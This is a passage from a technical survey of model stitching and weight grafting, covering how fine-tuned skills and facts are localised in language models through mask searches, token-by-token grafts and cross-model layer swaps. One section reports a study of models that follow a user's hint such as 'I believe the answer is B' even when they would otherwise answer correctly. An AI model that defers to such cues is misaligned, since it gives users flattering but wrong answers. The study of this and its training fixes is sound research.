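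They found a different pattern when they varied the number of training images, and having fewer images hurt the middle layers most. To test this without a connector, they trained the first three and last three layers on 5,000 images, froze them, and trained the middle of the network on the full dataset. The resulting network's accuracy was within 2 points of the original's. The finding about the middle layers is the most convincing of the claims about depth because a second kind of transplant also supports it.

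### When a stitch fails

A failed stitch has several possible causes besides missing information. The information may be in a form that an affine map can't convert, or the connector's training may have settled on a poor solution. Csiszárik and colleagues started the same connectors from 50 random settings and found that some finished much worse than others, so they treat the accuracy of any hybrid as a lower bound on what is possible. The donor may also be worse at the task. The network trained on stylised images reached only 49% when stitched into the ImageNet network, but it scored 56% on its own task.

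Balogh and Jelasity still accept a failure of task-loss matching as evidence that two layers differ, because layers that fail even the most lenient test are probably incompatible. This inference is reasonable for their experiments, where every connector started from a direct match. It would have been wrong for DINOv2 and SigLIP2 at layer 2, where giving the connector a better starting point raised the result from 25.1% to 51.7%.

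Clustered noise, in which the classes are perfectly separate, could serve as a check here. If it also fails at a given join, a real donor's failure there is little evidence of what the donor has or hasn't learned. If the noise succeeds and the donor still fails from several starting points, the donor's layer probably doesn't separate the classes in a way that an affine map can use. Earlier layers may still contain all the information needed to separate them, as the image's pixels do.

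## Swapping weights between a base model and its fine-tuned version

A connector makes a stitch hard to interpret because it can learn to do more than translate between the two networks. Researchers can leave it out when one network was fine-tuned from the other. They copy some of the fine-tuned weights directly into the base model, without further training, and test whether the base model gains the new skill or fact. The experiments in this section use these swaps to find out which of fine-tuning's changes matter, though some teams use them to improve a model.

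### The mask

Weight grafting needs two lists of weights in the same order and a mask that selects one list or the other in each place:

θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_base

The mask γ has one entry for every weight, 1 to take the fine-tuned value and 0 to keep the base model's, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Rearranging the formula gives the base model plus a selected part of the change:

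θ_graft = θ_base + γ ⊙ (θ_ft − θ_base)

If the base weights are (2, −1, 3), the fine-tuned weights are (2.1, 0.4, 2.8) and the mask is (0, 1, 0), the hybrid's weights are (2, 0.4, 3).

Fine-tuning usually keeps the base model's order of hidden units, so the copied weights fit into the hybrid without a connector. Gueta, Venezian and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale in *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Fine-tuned Language Models*. Fine-tuned models that perform well lie in well-defined regions of weight space, and any model inside such a region also performs well.

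As with the damaged modules in the section on controls, a graft's score S is easiest to read as a share of the full effect, which here is the effect of fine-tuning:

share restored = (S(graft) − S(base)) / (S(fine-tuned) − S(base))

The share is unreliable when fine-tuning barely changed the score, because the bottom of the fraction is then close to zero.

### A few thousand weights

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, asked how small a mask can be. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a text encoder similar to BERT, on 13 classification tasks and searched for a separate mask for each.

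The search starts from a mask γ₀ that selects the 0.001% of weights that fine-tuned the furthest from their base values. Every weight also gets an adjustable number S, and a function σ squeezes S into the range from 0 to 1. The working mask is

γ = γ₀ ⊙ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − γ₀) ⊙ σ(S)

At first σ(S) is close to 0 everywhere, so γ nearly equals γ₀. If σ(S) rises to 0.9 for a weight outside the starting mask, its entry in γ also rises to 0.9, and the hybrid takes mostly the fine-tuned value. For a weight inside the starting mask, the same rise lowers its entry to 0.1. The team adjusted S for 100 steps to reduce the hybrid's loss on the task, keeping both sets of weights fixed.

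The final masks selected at most 0.01% of the weights, or fewer than 8,500. The table gives scores in per cent for models fine-tuned on 4,096 examples per class. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Task | Fine-tuned score | Grafted score | Fine-tuned calibration error | Grafted calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 92.3 | 92.4 | 7.4 | 3.1 |
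| News topics (AG News) | 92.7 | 91.1 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Questions and answers (QNLI) | 88.0 | 84.7 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| Average, six single-sentence tasks | 92.0 | 91.3 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Average, six two-sentence tasks | 84.3 | 80.9 | 13.2 | 3.6 |

Panigrahi and colleagues summarise this as recovering at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. That measure slightly overstates the graft's success because it includes accuracy a model would get by guessing. On QNLI, which has two possible answers, the graft's 84.7% accuracy is 96% of the fine-tuned model's 88.0%. Measured from the 50% that guessing would give, the graft keeps 34.7 of 38 points, or 91%, which is still remarkable for one weight in 10,000.

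In control experiments, masks of the same size did much worse when they selected weights at random or selected the weights that had changed most. Grafting only the biases (the constants that a layer adds to its sums) also failed. When the team set the unselected weights to zero instead of their base values, even a mask covering 90% of the network captured no skill. The few thousand weights are therefore sufficient only in a model that already has nearly everything else the skill requires.

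The calibration columns show that the other 99.99% of the changes also affected the model. Without them, it gives nearly the same answers but is less overconfident. Grafted models were also more accurate than fully fine-tuned ones on some unfamiliar data. After training on opinions in news articles, for example, the grafted model was at least 5 points more accurate on film and business reviews. A graft that restores accuracy on one test therefore doesn't necessarily reproduce every effect of fine-tuning.

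### One sufficient set among many

The search stops once it finds a small set of weights that works. Suppose fine-tuning raises three weights from 0 to 1, all three feed the same sum, and the task needs that sum to reach 1. Grafting any one of the three into the base model is enough. A search restricted to a single weight would return one of them without identifying the other two.

There are more than 10^37,000 ways to choose 8,500 weights from 85 million, and choosing among them to minimise the task loss is itself a kind of training. LaPerm, described in an earlier section, trained whole networks only by rearranging their random weights, so selection can improve performance considerably. The random masks don't test this effect because they put fine-tuned values in random positions without a search. A closer control would replace the fine-tuned changes with random ones of the same size, then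 search for the best mask. Excluding the first mask's weights and searching again would directly test whether other sets are also sufficient.

*Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) compares a second search method with Panigrahi and colleagues' on twelve language tasks and reports similar accuracy. The two methods could choose different weights and still reach similar accuracy, so this result would be evidence for a single location only if a comparison showed that their masks also overlapped.

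There is also evidence that fine-tuning can store a skill in weights that it doesn't ordinarily rely on. BitFit, which trains only the biases and freezes everything else, reached 87.8% on QNLI, about the same as full fine-tuning. Yet grafting the biases from a fully fine-tuned model failed. The biases can therefore learn this task well when trained alone, but may play little role in it when the whole network is trained.

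Whether a small set exists also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. The results above come from plain stochastic gradient descent. After fine-tuning on a single task with AdamW, a more common choice for language models, no small graft performed well. Small grafts worked again when fine-tuning included a penalty on the total movement of the weights. AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight separately, which probably spreads the change over many more of them. The two optimisers reach similar accuracy here, so compactness seems to depend more on how the model is trained than on the skill it learns.

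Panigrahi and colleagues then trained one model on eight tasks at once and searched for a mask for each task. Each mask restored between 82% and 97% of the gain on its own task. Most did little for unrelated tasks, and some lowered accuracy on them below the base model's. This is good evidence that the masks are task-specific and do more than make the model answer in the right format.

The team describes the masks as almost disjoint. Pairs of masks shared between 7% and 43% of their weights, with the largest overlaps between similar tasks. If these masks were about as small as the single-task ones, two random masks would share around 0.01%, so even 7% is far above chance. Interpreting the figures also requires knowing how much two searches for the same task would overlap. If two searches for "sentiment" shared only 40%, a 43% overlap between different tasks would hardly show that they are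 stored in different places.

### Choosing weights token by token

Nief and colleagues graft whole matrices instead of scattered weights, and they choose the matrices in advance instead of searching for them. Their method, dynamic weight grafting, also makes a separate choice at every token position:

weights of component c at token t = θ_c(fine-tuned) if γ_c(t) = 1, and θ_c(base) if γ_c(t) = 0

The model processes the sentence one token at a time, and the software swaps the chosen matrices in before each token and out again afterwards. Attention stores a key and a value for every token, which later tokens use. If the model processes a token with fine-tuned weights, the effects of fine-tuning can therefore reach later tokens through the stored key and value, even if those tokens run on base weights.

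The team used GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights, 48 layers), Pythia (2.8 billion, 32 layers), Gemma 1.1 (2.2 billion, 18 layers) and Llama 3.2 (1.2 billion, 16 layers). They generated 1,000 records of films with invented titles and real actors, so the base models could not have already stored who co-starred in them. They wrote up each record using five article templates and five shorter ones, then fine-tuned each model on the resulting 10,000 or so texts.

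In the main test, the team gave the model an unfinished sentence, such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and checked whether it continued with the right co-star. They varied the positions at which the model used its fine-tuned weights, and at each chosen position the model used all of those weights.

| Positions with fine-tuned weights | Result on the main test |
|---|---|
| None | Near zero |
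| All | Full fine-tuned accuracy |
| First actor's name and last token | Nearly full accuracy in all four models |
| Last token only | 53% in Gemma; much weaker in GPT2-XL and Pythia |
| First actor's name only | Some accuracy, most of it in GPT2-XL |
| All except the last token | Near zero, except in GPT2-XL |
| All except the name and the last token | Near zero in all four models |

The model seems to have two routes to the answer. In the first, which Nief and colleagues call enrichment, the fine-tuned weights add information about the co-star while the model processes the actor's name. Base weights at the last token can then retrieve that information through attention. In the second, which they call recall, the model processes the name with base weights, so the resulting trace contains nothing from fine-tuning. The fine-tuned weights at the last token then use this trace to retrieve the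 co-star.

Fine-tuned weights at either position are sometimes sufficient, but the sixth row shows that three of the models needed them at the last token on this sentence. With base weights there and fine-tuned weights at every earlier token, their accuracy fell close to zero. The corresponding test for the name uses base weights on the name and fine-tuned weights everywhere else. In this configuration, all four sample outputs from Llama failed to include the right co-star among the five most likely tokens, though four sentences are only an illustration.

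GPT2-XL did much better with the last token on base weights. Nief and colleagues suggest that tokens between the name and the end, such as "starred", can extract the co-star from the enriched name and pass it along. The bottom row supports part of this explanation. GPT2-XL failed like the others when the name also ran on base weights, so the tokens in between were not enough by themselves.

### How much a top-five score can hide

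The scores above count an answer as correct if the right name is among the model's five most likely next tokens. Nief and colleagues chose this rule because a name can begin with several different tokens, and grafted models often give a high probability to common words such as "the". But the rule is lenient, which matters most for the claim that a single position is sufficient.

The paper shows five randomly chosen outputs from Gemma with fine-tuned weights at the last token only. Four count as correct, but the right name was the model's first choice in only one of those. In another of the four, the model gave the right name a probability of 3.5% and a wrong one 92%. With stricter scoring, the single positions did worse across the whole test set, but the ranking of the configurations stayed the same. "Sufficient" here often means only that a graft moves the right name up the list, not that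 the model outputs it.

The overall pattern was much the same when the team invented the actors too, or assigned real actors to the wrong real films. It also appeared when the question ended with "An actor named", so the last token need not be the word that expresses the relation. Gentler fine-tuning, with a tenth of the learning rate and some unrelated text mixed in, gave the same pattern but weaker results for each single position.

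A final test used Gemma and Wikipedia articles about 20 films released after the model. Swapping weights at both positions again restored nearly all of the fine-tuned accuracy, while swapping them everywhere else did no better than the base model. Either position alone restored less than it had with the invented films. The evidence is therefore stronger that the two positions play complementary roles than that either one is sufficient, which seems to depend on heavy training with repetitive sentences.

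### From a position to a component

The same matrices process every token, so a network can't store anything at a particular token position. Grafting at the last token brings in the entire fine-tuned network for one step. We can learn from the result when the model uses the changed weights, but not which ones it uses.

To find out which, Nief and colleagues needed a recipient model that could do the task but lacked the fact. They made one using a known weakness of language models. A model trained on "A starred with B" usually can't name A when asked who starred with B. They trained a "task model" on sentences in one order only, such as Tom Cruise followed by Josh Hartnett, and a "relation model" on both orders. When asked about Josh Hartnett, the task model gives the right kind of answer but fails to name Tom Cruise.

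They then grafted parts of the relation model into the task model at the last token. An attention layer's output matrix, O, mixes what the heads have fetched from other tokens and adds the result to the residual stream. In Gemma and Llama, grafting O and the MLPs worked nearly as well as grafting all the attention and MLP weights. Restricting the graft to the last quarter of the layers still restored most of the fine-tuned performance. Leaving out O and grafting only the MLPs reduced top-five accuracy by 29%.

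Both models had already learned the queries, keys and values for this task, so the first experiment doesn't show that they are unimportant. A second experiment used the base model as the recipient. It took attention from the task model at both the actor's name and the last token, and it took O and the MLPs from the relation model at the last token, in the second half of the layers. This hybrid of three models recovered 63%. It needed both the task model's attention at the name and the relation model's late layers at the last token.

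The same late weights are therefore nearly sufficient in the task model, but the base model needs other trained parts as well. The first comparison locates only the differences between the two fine-tuned models. It misses anything they share, including whatever the task model had learned about Cruise and Hartnett from reading their names in the other order. It still shows that these two models mainly needed changes to O and the late MLPs to answer in the new direction.

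The conclusion doesn't extend to GPT2-XL and Pythia, whose last-token recall was much weaker. Nief and colleagues suspect that newer models have more expressive attention, but the four models also differ in their training data, position encodings and several other ways. The paper doesn't trace the enrichment route to particular components, so it's still unclear where GPT2-XL keeps the information it adds to a name.

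Even when the evidence for a location is strong, changing weights elsewhere may also change the answer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that they could alter a fact stored during pretraining by editing weights outside the location that localisation methods identified. They used other methods and studied other facts, but their result is a reason not to treat the late MLPs as the only place to intervene.

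### Why patching gives a different map

As the first section mentioned, activation patching can attribute an effect to one component when an earlier one produced it. Suppose, for example, that the residual stream carries a single number, the strength of the evidence for the right co-star. In the fine-tuned model, layer 1 adds 3 to this number and layer 2 adds nothing. In the base model, neither layer adds anything.

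| Change to the base model | Evidence after layer 1 | Evidence after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Patch in the fine-tuned activation after layer 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Graft the fine-tuned weights of layer 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Graft the fine-tuned weights of layer 1 | 3 | 3 |

Patching the activation after layer 2 restores the evidence completely, even though layer 2 only passed it along. Grafting changes a layer's computation but not its input, so it attributes the evidence to layer 1. Patching from the base model into the fine-tuned one has the same problem, and overwriting an early activation may also erase information that determines which tokens to attend to.

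This explains a disagreement that Nief and colleagues discuss. Earlier researchers had found that disabling attention damaged factual recall more than disabling the MLPs did, while the grafts point to O and the MLPs. Both findings can be true because the model needs attention to fetch information about the actor, but attention doesn't necessarily have to change when the model learns another fact of the same kind.

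Grafts can also fail because the mixed parts don't fit together, which can happen in any hybrid that isn't trained further. Nief and colleagues saw grafted models put most of their probability on "the" or on punctuation. They think mixing informed and uninformed features may push a model back towards its most common words, and that features could also cancel each other in unexpected ways.

The number of possible grafts is another limit. A ten-token sentence in an 18-layer model with only two components per layer has 360 switches, and so 2^360 configurations. The team tested a few that earlier research had made plausible. The untested configurations may include other routes to the fact, but on the test sentences any such route must use at least one of the two positions, because grafting everything except those positions gave a near-zero result.

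### Changes of a few questions in a thousand

Two studies from 2026 swap whole blocks of layers at every token position. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied the stage that turns a base model into one that follows instructions. In one experiment they replaced a fifth of the layers in a base model with the corresponding layers from its instruction-tuned descendant. They report these changes for OLMo2-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

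| Layers replaced | Change in MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| First fifth | −0.001 |
| Middle | +0.003 |
| Last fifth | −0.002 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest, based on this pattern, that the new knowledge from fine-tuning is stored mainly in the middle layers. They acknowledge that the effects are small but say the trend is consistent across datasets and models.

The changes in accuracy are too small to support that reading. Zhao and colleagues used samples of 1,000 questions for several of their other measurements. If they did so here, the changes amount to one, three and two questions. Even the full MMLU test, which has about 14,000 questions, would leave a lot of noise. Suppose a swap changes whether the model is right on 5% of the questions, in either direction with equal probability. On the full test, that is 700 questions, and the net change would typically be about √700, or 26 questions.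 This is 0.002 in accuracy, about the size of the effects in the table. On 1,000 questions, the typical net change would be 0.007, more than twice the largest effect in the table.

A consistent trend across many models and tests could be meaningful even if each effect is tiny. Showing such a trend would require a confidence interval for every swap, or at least a count of how often the middle block came out ahead. Swapping in blocks from several fine-tuning runs with different seeds would also help show how much the pattern varies.

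Even with better statistics, there may be little for a swap to restore, because MMLU mostly tests what a model learned in pretraining and fine-tuning may have added little to that. Both the numerator and denominator of the share restored could then be near zero. Zhao and colleagues attribute the small effects to how similar the two models are internally. Earlier measurements of instruction-tuned models found blocks so close to the base model's that swapping them usually had no effect, and the MMLU results look similar.

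Their explanation for the drop at the end also undermines the conclusion about the middle. They argue that late layers depend closely on their neighbours, so replacing them out of context does harm. If so, a drop reflects poor fit and doesn't show how much new knowledge the late layers contain. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the weights of the late layers most, which doesn't prove that these layers matter most but leaves that possibility open.

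The study found larger effects in another experiment, which used LoRA, a method that freezes a model and trains small additions to its weights. The team trained additions in one fifth of the layers at a time. In OLMo2-7B, training a single inner fifth gave a score of 37.5% on school mathematics problems, against 28% for training additions throughout the network. This result helps in choosing where to train, but as with BitFit, ordinary fine-tuning doesn't necessarily make its changes there.

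### Shares that add up to more than the whole

A block swap is more informative when fine-tuning has clearly changed the model's behaviour on the test. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that tend to follow a hint such as "I believe the answer is B", even when they would otherwise have answered correctly. They compared several versions of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way with and without the hint, and then investigated which layers contained the fix.

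They divided each network into four blocks around a few attention heads that earlier work had shown carry the hint's influence to the answer. Two blocks come before these heads, one contains them and one comes after. The team copied the trained attention weights of one block at a time into the original model. They tested questions that the original got right without the hint and wrong with it, so the original scores zero by construction. The table gives the share of the trained model's resistance that each hybrid reproduces.

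| Model, and what training made consistent | First block | Second block | Block with the heads | Last block | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, activations | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.62 |
| Llama, attention patterns | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 1.63 |
| Llama, answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 1.96 |
| Gemma, activations | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 1.40 |
| Gemma, attention patterns | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 1.38 |
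| Gemma, answers | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 1.52 |

These three training methods changed only attention weights, and the four blocks cover every layer, so copying all four would reproduce the trained model exactly, with a share of 1. The shares for the individual blocks add up to between 1.38 and 1.96. Gupta and colleagues warn that the shares aren't additive, because two blocks can each reproduce most of the same fix.

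The cat classifier in the section on resets had this kind of redundancy, since either of its two trained blocks was enough to produce the right label. Grafting either block alone into the untrained network would restore the whole skill, so the two shares would add up to 2. The shares therefore can't be read as the fraction of the skill that each block contains.

The overlap must be substantial in at least one real case. For the Llama model with consistent activations, the researchers also counted how many of the trained model's 64 corrected answers each hybrid got right. The first block reproduced 69% of them and the second 66%. These two sets must share at least 35% of the answers, so either block alone was enough for at least about 22 of the 64 questions. The four-cell test in the next section would measure their actual interaction by testing the blocks separately and together.

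The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of block. In the Llama model that had learned consistent answers, the first block's share was 0.71 by the table's measure, but the block accounted for only 0.51 of the trained model's own corrections. The table's measure also counts hints that the hybrid resisted but the fully trained model still followed.

The contrast between early and late layers is much stronger evidence than anything in the MMLU swaps. In five of the six rows, the last block restores no more than 0.08, while each block before the heads restores about half or more. The sixth row is less certain, since its last block restores 0.25 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.36), and all the Llama results come from one training seed. The swap can't test a fourth version of the training, which uses reinforcement learning, because that version also changed MLP and output weights.

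Training mostly changed the layers before the known heads, but when a model still followed a hint, the hint acted through those same heads as before. Gupta and colleagues took the questions on which a model still followed a hint after training and reset these heads' activations to their values without the hint. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors, about the same share as in the original models.

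## Crossing the early and late layers of two related models

When researchers copy one block of layers at a time, several blocks can each seem to hold most of the same skill, as happened with the models trained to resist hints. Measuring how two parts depend on each other takes four runs: neither part swapped, only the first swapped, only the second swapped, and both swapped. If the two models are a base model and its descendant, these swaps require no training and no connector.

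### Copying activations between two models

The idea grew out of cross-model activation patching, which Prakash, Shaham and colleagues introduced in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). Researchers give two related models the same input and copy activations from one into the other, whereas ordinary activation patching runs one model on two inputs.

The team studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. The model reads which of seven boxes holds each object, such as the apple in Box F and the computer in Box Q, then has to complete "Box F contains the". It got 66% of these right. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%, although that training didn't involve boxes. In the base model, 72 attention heads alone matched the full model's score, and the same heads reached 72% to 73% in the arithmetic models. Fine-tuning had apparently strengthened a mechanism that was already there.

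To find the step that had improved, Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of selected heads from the arithmetic models into the base model. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name was enough to raise the base model's performance to that of the fine-tuned models. Copying those of the heads that pass on the object's position also helped a lot.

As with any patch, this doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the fetching heads. They could have kept their old weights and received better information about position.

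In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) explains how measuring such patches separately can count one effect twice. Suppose fine-tuning raises component u's output by 1, and component v passes that output on to the score. Patching either component alone raises the score by 1, and so does patching both. Asiaee therefore uses single patches only to rank components, then measures the chosen set together. In small Pythia models fine-tuned on general knowledge or biomedical questions, patching five components recovered more than 90% of the gain in the likelihood of the right answer, though other sets might do as well.

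The effect also depends on which part of an activation one copies. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that copying the periodic components of a fine-tuned model's activations raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, while copying a few directions in which the two models' activations differed most raised it to 73.0%.

### The four-cell test

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, avoids the double counting by swapping all the late layers at once. Zhou picks a boundary, for example after 60% of the layers, runs a prompt through the early layers of either the base model B or its descendant D, and passes the activations for every token to the late layers of either model. The late layers compute everything from these activations, so crossing the models this way is equivalent to building a hybrid from one model's early weights and the other's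 late weights. If fine-tuning left the late layers unchanged, swapping them has no effect, however much their input has improved.

Call the state at the boundary U and the late layers L. The score is the descendant's preference for its own next token:

Y(U, L) = logit of the descendant's token − logit of the base model's token

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Raising Y by 1 multiplies the odds of the descendant's token against the base model's by about 2.7. The effect of swapping in the descendant's late layers is then, on base states and on the descendant's own states:

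Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

The interaction is the difference between them:

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

This is the same calculation as the interaction between attention and MLPs in selective transfer, except that nothing is trained after the swap.

Zhou has both models continue the same prompt, always taking the most likely next token, until their tokens first differ. Y compares the two tokens at that position.

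### Three toy cases

Suppose the outcome is simply 1 if the network has a skill and 0 if it doesn't. The base model scores 0 and the descendant scores 1, and the hybrids decide the rest:

| Case | Both halves base | Only late half fine-tuned | Only early half fine-tuned | Both halves fine-tuned | Δ_B | Δ_D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The late half is enough | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
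| Both halves are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Either half is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A single swap gives the right answer only in the first case. When the skill needs both halves, returning the descendant's late layers to their base values removes it, which suggests that it was stored in those layers, but grafting the same layers into the base model has no effect, which suggests that it was stored elsewhere.

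When either half is enough to produce the skill, the errors are reversed. Grafting in the late half brings the skill, so that half seems to store it, but resetting the late half of the descendant does no harm, which makes it look irrelevant. Both researchers have done the experiment correctly, and they would need each other's result to notice the problem.

Zhou recommends reporting the interaction C together with Δ_B, because C would again be 0 if the early half alone were enough, since the late swap would then do nothing on either kind of state. C also has no direction, because swapping the early layers instead of the late ones gives the same value. A positive C means that the two halves work better together, but it doesn't show which half depends on the other.

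C also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose the preference for the descendant's token starts at −3 and each fine-tuned half adds 2. The four scores are −3, −1, −1 and 1, so the contributions add up and C is 0. If we record only whether the descendant's token scores higher, the outcomes are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and C is +1. An interaction in a model's final answers may therefore come from applying a threshold to the score.

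### Instruction-tuned models

Zhou tested five base models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned descendants on 600 prompts covering conversation, formatting and safety. On average, the descendant's late layers raised the preference for the descendant's token by 0.759 logits when given the base model's states and by 2.439 when given the descendant's own states. The difference between these two effects, called the interaction, was 1.680 logits (95% interval 1.603 to 1.757). It was positive for every pair of models, ranging from 1.253 for Llama to 2.534 for Mistral.

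Grafting the descendant's late layers into the base model would thus show less than a third of the effect of removing them from the descendant. In terms of odds, the late layers roughly double the preference for the descendant's token when they receive the base model's states, and multiply it by about 11 when they receive the descendant's own states.

On base states, the swap also changed the top token in 48.6% of cases, but it made the descendant's token the top one in only 22.3% of all cases. On the descendant's own states, the figures were 52.9% and 51.3%. The late layers change the base model's top token about as often in either setting, but they reliably change it to the descendant's only with the early layers they were trained with. A threshold like the one in the last example could account for part of this gap.

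Other descendants behave differently. Zhou compared seven released descendants of the same Llama-3.1-8B base on the same 1,400 prompts. The three Tulu models come from successive stages of one training run. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. The second is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and the third is reinforcement learning.

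| Descendant | Interaction (logits) |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tulu after SFT | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 1.39 |
| Meta Instruct | 1.57 |
| Hermes-3 | 1.65 |
| Tulu after DPO | 1.73 |
| Tulu, final | 2.20 |

OpenMath2, which was fine-tuned on mathematics, is the closest real example of a model whose late layers are enough by themselves. On mathematical prompts, its late layers added 3.430 logits when given states from the base model's early layers and 3.275 when given states from its own. The interaction was −0.154, and its interval included zero. So a large effect of the late layers doesn't imply that they depend on retrained early layers. An average near zero could still combine positive interactions on some prompts with negative ones on others.

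The interaction also depends on the prompts. A version of the same base model trained further on biomedical text had an interaction of 0.018 on the common prompts but 0.283 on biomedical ones. These models differ in their data, training methods and update sizes, so the comparison can't show which difference produces a high interaction.

### The same answers, requested in two ways

To isolate one cause, Zhou trained pairs of models that differed only in how the prompt specified the answer's format. Each problem had four versions of the answer: plain text, JSON, XML and the answer spelled backwards. One model in each pair learned to produce them from ordinary instructions, and the other from invented codes, such as "::DAX::", which meant nothing to the base model. The problems, answers and training settings were identical, and every model used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time.

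The table gives the interaction for three training seeds on each of two base models.

| Base model and seed | Ordinary instruction | Invented code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, first | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, second | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, third | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, third | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

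The codes raised the interaction in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.56 logits on Qwen and 4.18 on Llama. Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers already represent a request for JSON in a way that retrained late layers can use. A new code first has to acquire a meaning, which the retrained early layers can supply.

The direction of this result is more secure than its size. The experiment used only three seeds, and on Qwen the largest difference is three times the smallest. The choice of comparison token also matters. Zhou initially scored the two models in a pair against wrong tokens that usually differed, then switched to a shared one after an initial analysis revealed the problem. Scoring only the right token leaves the Llama figure at 4.13 but reduces the Qwen figure to 2.15, with an interval that starts at 0.06.

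Two of the three Llama models trained on codes still have negative interactions, so their late layers have more effect on the base model's states than on their own. Training on new codes raises the interaction, but it doesn't always make the early and late layers depend on each other.

### Alignment, boundaries and disruption

A positive interaction could mean that the descendant's early layers compute something new that the late layers need, or that they provide the same information in slightly different coordinates, like the two toy networks that kept x1 in different slots. To test the second explanation, Zhou fitted a rotation between the two models' states on half the prompts and applied it on the other half. The average interaction for the five instruction-tuned pairs was 1.609 before the correction and 1.615 after. This rules out a single overall rotation as the explanation, but more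 complicated mismatches remain possible.

The interaction stayed positive at every boundary from 40% of the depth to the last block, but it fell from 1.795 with a cut at the halfway point to 0.340 when only the last block was swapped. Because its size depends on where the cut is made, figures from different boundaries aren't directly comparable.

The size of the interaction also depends on the position in the text. At randomly chosen later disagreements between the two models, it was 56% as large as at the first. The averages above therefore describe places where the models clearly diverge, and the interaction would probably be smaller at typical tokens. Zhou describes the test as a measure of local compatibility between the halves. It doesn't measure how well a hybrid would write a whole answer.

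Another way to deal with poor fit is to measure and subtract it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) crosses the early and late layers of an SFT checkpoint and the final model while they do arithmetic in words. The experiment copies a short stretch of activations from a problem with a carry to one without, or the reverse. As a control, it also copies activations between the checkpoints on the same problem, where any change must come from crossing the models. After this correction, the experiment found no sign that either model's late layers read the carry better from their own early layers than from the other model's. With only 15 pairs of problems, it could easily have missed a moderate preference.

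### One cut, two sets of texts

Whether both halves are needed can depend on the inputs, even with the same two models and the same boundary. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The sensitivity score is 0 if the model can't distinguish the two, positive if it tends to rate AI texts as more AI-like, and negative if it tends to rate human texts as more AI-like.

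Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the 8-billion-parameter model Apertus worse at this on both short chat messages and textbook summaries. The table shows the results of Laubrock's crossing of its first 8 layers with the remaining 24.

| First 8 layers | Last 24 layers | Short chats | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | −0.23 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.31 | −0.50 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | −0.27 | 0.59 |
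| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.73 | −0.04 |

On the chats, putting the base model's first 8 layers into the fine-tuned model removed nearly all the effect of fine-tuning. Putting the fine-tuned model's first 8 layers into the base model produced little of that effect, and moving the first 16 was needed to produce all of it. Zhou's formula splits the total change in score, −0.50, into −0.08 from the early layers alone, −0.04 from the late layers alone, and −0.38 from the interaction between them. This is close to the toy case in which both halves are needed. A researcher who ran only the first test would have concluded that the early layers were the source of the change.

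The asymmetry disappears on the textbook summaries. There, the fine-tuned early layers were enough to ruin the base model's judgment, and the hybrid did even worse than the fully fine-tuned model. Hybrids can also do better than both original models, as Apertus did when only its first layer was fine-tuned, scoring 0.73. On these summaries, 6 of 18 Apertus hybrids scored reliably outside the range of the two original models, which is a reason to interpret hybrid results in general with caution.

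None of the Apertus hybrids did on a control task, judging whether factual statements are true, where fine-tuning had hardly changed performance. But the models were good at that task, and a small disturbance is more likely to change a judgment that is close to a guess. Laubrock acknowledges that a task at which both models perform near chance would be a fairer control.

Laubrock then swapped activations at selected tokens instead of whole layers. Halfway through the network, swapping the activations on the text being judged made almost no difference. Swapping them on all the tokens after the text, including the question and the cue "Antwort:" ("Answer:"), transferred most or all of the difference between the models. On the chats, for example, this swap moved the Apertus base model from −0.23 to −0.75 when it received the fine-tuned activations. Swapping only the question's tokens moved it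 to −0.46, so much of the effect came from the answer cue.

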